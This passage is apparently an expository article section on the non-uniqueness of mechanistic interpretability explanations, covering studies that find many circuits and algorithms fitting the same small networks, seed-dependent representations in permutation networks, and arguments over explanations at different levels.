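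They searched in two ways. In one, they tested every part of the network as a network of its own and found 85 that still gave the right answers. They then listed every way to read the units in each of these circuits as logical steps, which gave 45,543 readings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

In the other, they started with two possible algorithms and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping values between cases and checking that the answer changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

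A unit can be interpreted in several ways, depending on the cut-off applied to its activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs and its activation equals the number that are "yes". The unit means "at least one" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "both" with a cut-off of 1.5.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

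These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. Two circuits that differ by a single link count separately, and so does the same algorithm in another group of units. The main task also has only four possible inputs, which makes it easy to fit. When a network had to learn several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But the problem remains even if one ignores small variations, because two different algorithms passed the same test in one network.

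Méloux and colleagues argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because a small difference in size is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. The proofs by Wu and colleagues meet this requirement, because every weight that departs from the explanation can increase the difference in step 3.

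### Equally accurate networks with different variables

Separate networks can also solve the same problem with different hidden variables. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on permutations of five objects, using the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Most learned the sign representation and the common 4×4 one, but some learned others, and the number of representations also varied between networks.

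He et al. prove that chance can decide which representation dominates each hidden unit for groups where order doesn't matter, such as adding hours on a clock. The representation with an initial advantage almost surely becomes dominant, and the others shrink exponentially.

Similarly, if homework habits and attention predict exam results equally well because pupils who have one usually have the other, one network may rely on homework habits and another on attention, depending on their starting weights. This is one possible reason the order of constructs changed in the Estonian study.

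One could tell these two school networks apart with pupils who have good homework habits but poor attention. Other networks agree on every possible input and still use different variables. Here are two for the task that Méloux and colleagues studied, with 1 for "yes":

| Inputs | Correct answer | Network 1: "at least one", "both" | Network 2: "only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|---|
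| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Network 1's hidden layer doesn't preserve which input was "yes", and network 2's doesn't distinguish two "yes" inputs from two "no" inputs. A new task that needs the missing information would reveal this difference. The inductive bias probe is based on the same idea.

A variable that matters in one accurate network may thus be absent from the next. Generalising about what many networks have in common is safer. Every permutation network used some representations, but which ones varied. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a common pattern across tasks. It argues that networks trained on clock-like addition use approximate cosets, which would connect them with the permutation networks.

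### Explanations at different levels

A common reply is that several explanations of a network can all be true because they describe it at different levels. Méloux and colleagues accept this and count two explanations as conflicting only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way.

The reply works when one explanation can be translated into the other. Where the combined account holds, it settles much of the dispute about permutations. In that account, the hidden layer's result is the matrix of the combined permutation, and its units compute it by comparing places. Multiplying two 3×3 permutation matrices involves the same comparison, because the entry for "X goes to place 3" is 1 only if one permutation sends X to the place whose contents the other moves to place 3.

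Some claims no longer hold when one explanation is translated into the other. Stander and colleagues doubted that the representations were really connected to what the units were doing, but Wu and colleagues needed them to explain the units' values.

A correct explanation of a network may be hard to find when the network is described in the wrong terms. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, studied networks that multiply numbers and output the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 7, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Listing the possible answers in this order turns multiplication into addition of positions and makes regular patterns in the hidden units easier to see.

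Sivasankar measured how many units shared a pattern in 60 networks with larger primes. The measure always reached a fixed threshold earlier with the special order than with the usual order or a random one. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because even untrained networks scored higher with the special order. After a correction for this, the special order still reached the threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. A researcher who used the usual order would therefore tend to conclude that the same network became organised later.

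The reply about levels fails when two explanations predict different results for the same change inside the network, because at most one prediction can be right. Suppose one researcher reads a hidden unit as "both inputs are yes" and another reads it as "only the first input is yes". If only the second input is "yes", the unit is off under both readings and the network outputs "yes". Switching the unit on should change the output to "no" if the unit means "both", but leave it at "yes" if it means "only the first".

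One can also argue that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Which of two equally good explanations is true may not matter to someone who only wants to predict a network's answers, but it matters a great deal to a school that wants to raise exam results if one explanation points to homework habits and the other to attention.
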